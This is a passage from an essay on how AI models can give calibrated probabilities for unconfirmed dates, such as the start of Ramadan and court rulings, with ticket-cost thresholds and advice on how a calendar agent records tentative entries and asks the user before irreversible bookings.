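The last row uses the earlier example of a neighbour with about a 60% chance of starting on Wednesday. All three dates were "subject to confirmation", but the traveller should not have made the same choice for each.

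With many "flexible" tickets, the traveller still pays the difference in fare. If moving the trip would cost 100, flexibility prevents a loss of only 300, and the threshold rises to about 13%. The traveller could also wait for the announcement before booking. If waiting would raise the fare by 25, it is cheaper than paying 40 for flexibility, but at a 3% risk, buying the ordinary ticket now is still the best choice.

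The rule compares average costs, so it suits people who can absorb the loss. Someone who would struggle to replace a lost 400 might reasonably pay for flexibility when the chance of losing it is 5%. The loss may also exceed the ticket price, for instance if a wrong date means missing the festival with family. The model can't determine these amounts, but it can give the probability and the rule and let the user supply them.

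The probability doesn't have to be exact. With these prices, the advice is the same whether the chance of another date is 15% or 40%. If the model's estimate is 15% and the true chance is 8%, the traveller pays 40 to avoid an expected loss of 32, so the mistake costs 8 on average.

### Tentative entries in a calendar

An AI agent that manages someone's calendar may act on a date weeks after looking it up. If it saves only "Ramadan begins, 18 February", nobody who opens the entry later, including the agent, can tell whether the date was a forecast or an announcement. The entry needs the same information as a good answer, plus the time of the next check:

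| Field | Saved on 10 February 2026 | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Event and place | First day of Ramadan, Saudi Arabia | The same |
| Date | Wednesday 18 February | Wednesday 18 February |
| Label | Tentative | Confirmed |
| Probability | 85% | Not needed |
| Alternative | Thursday 19 February, 15% | None |
| Deciding body | Supreme Court | Supreme Court |
| Source and date checked | Official calendar, 10 February | Court's announcement, 17 February |
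| Next check | 15 February, then the evening of 17 February | Evening of 18 March, for Eid |

The iCalendar status label can hold only the third row, so the agent has to put the probability and the alternative in the description or a separate field. On 15 February, the agent checks for the court's call to look for the crescent, which confirms the evening of the decision. That evening, it checks for the announcement. If it finds nothing, it should leave the entry tentative and check again later, since a failed search doesn't show that the court confirmed the expected date.

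If the court had chosen Thursday, the agent would have had to move the first day of the fast and also move the Eid check to 19 March. It should store such links between dates, and change the existing entry when a date moves so that the user doesn't end up with two entries for the same event.

When a court ruling has no scheduled date, the agent can create a task to check the court's website on each day the court issues decisions, rather than entering the ruling on a particular day. It should check again before doing anything that relies on the case's status, such as telling a client by email that the case is pending.

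Under the principles for agents that OpenAI added to its Model Spec in September 2025, an agent should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. A non-refundable ticket or an invitation to two hundred guests is harder to undo than a tentative entry, so the agent should ask the user before buying or sending anything based on a tentative date, and give the probability when it asks. Between checks, it should contact the user only if the news could change a decision, for example if the chance of another date has risen above the threshold for a flexible ticket.

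### Objections

The sample answers give the likely date in the second sentence, where someone who only wants a date can quickly find it. Some people will still find these answers too long for that reader, and they have a point, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But most of the damage from hedging comes from vague warnings that push the date further down or replace it. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, such warnings also reduced trust more than numbers did.

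A percentage can also look more precise than it is, and "about 85%" is a fair way to show that the number is rough. Nobody knows that the chance of a Wednesday start was 85% and not 80%, but being off by five points worsens the Brier score by only 0.0025 on average. If the model instead wrote "probably" for an 85% chance and the reader took it to mean 60%, the reader's error would worsen the score by 0.0625 on average, 25 times as much.

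The objection is stronger when the model has nothing to base a number on. Language models have often been overconfident, and in Terranova and colleagues' tests their stated percentages matched their accuracy less well than their hedged wording did. A model should base its percentage on a base rate, a market price or other evidence, and name the source. If it has no evidence, as with a vote by a local committee it knows nothing about, it should say so and offer at most a wide range.

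The sample answers name the deciding authority and also help the user plan until it acts. Some people would prefer a model to only name the authority, because only the Supreme Court can start Ramadan in Saudi Arabia and users may come to treat a model's forecast as the decision. This caution is right for religious duties. Someone who asks which day they must begin fasting should follow the announcement of the authority they recognise, whatever the forecast was. But on 10 February the court had not yet announced a date, so sending someone who needed to book a flight to its website would have left them to guess.

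The hardest objection to dismiss is that forecasts may influence the decision. Kordi thinks some observers report a crescent because they expect one, and a confident forecast from an assistant with a billion users could strengthen that expectation. Silver describes journalists and bettors reinforcing each other's belief in the papal favourites. An influential forecast would also be hard to test, because it would look well calibrated if it helped cause the result it predicted.

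A model's forecast probably adds little to the existing influences on the decisions discussed here. The Saudi government publishes its calendar years ahead, and anyone can see the market's odds on a rate decision. Both would still be public if the model withheld its forecast. A forecast could have more influence on a parish council or small tribunal whose decisions nobody else forecasts, but there seems to be no research on this. A model can reduce the risk of influencing a decision by naming its sources, so that readers don't mistake a repeated market price for independent evidence.

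A good answer should also consider who is asking. As Hart's criticism of Holmes implies, a tribunal member who wants help with a case needs the rules, the facts and the arguments on each side rather than a forecast of their own ruling.
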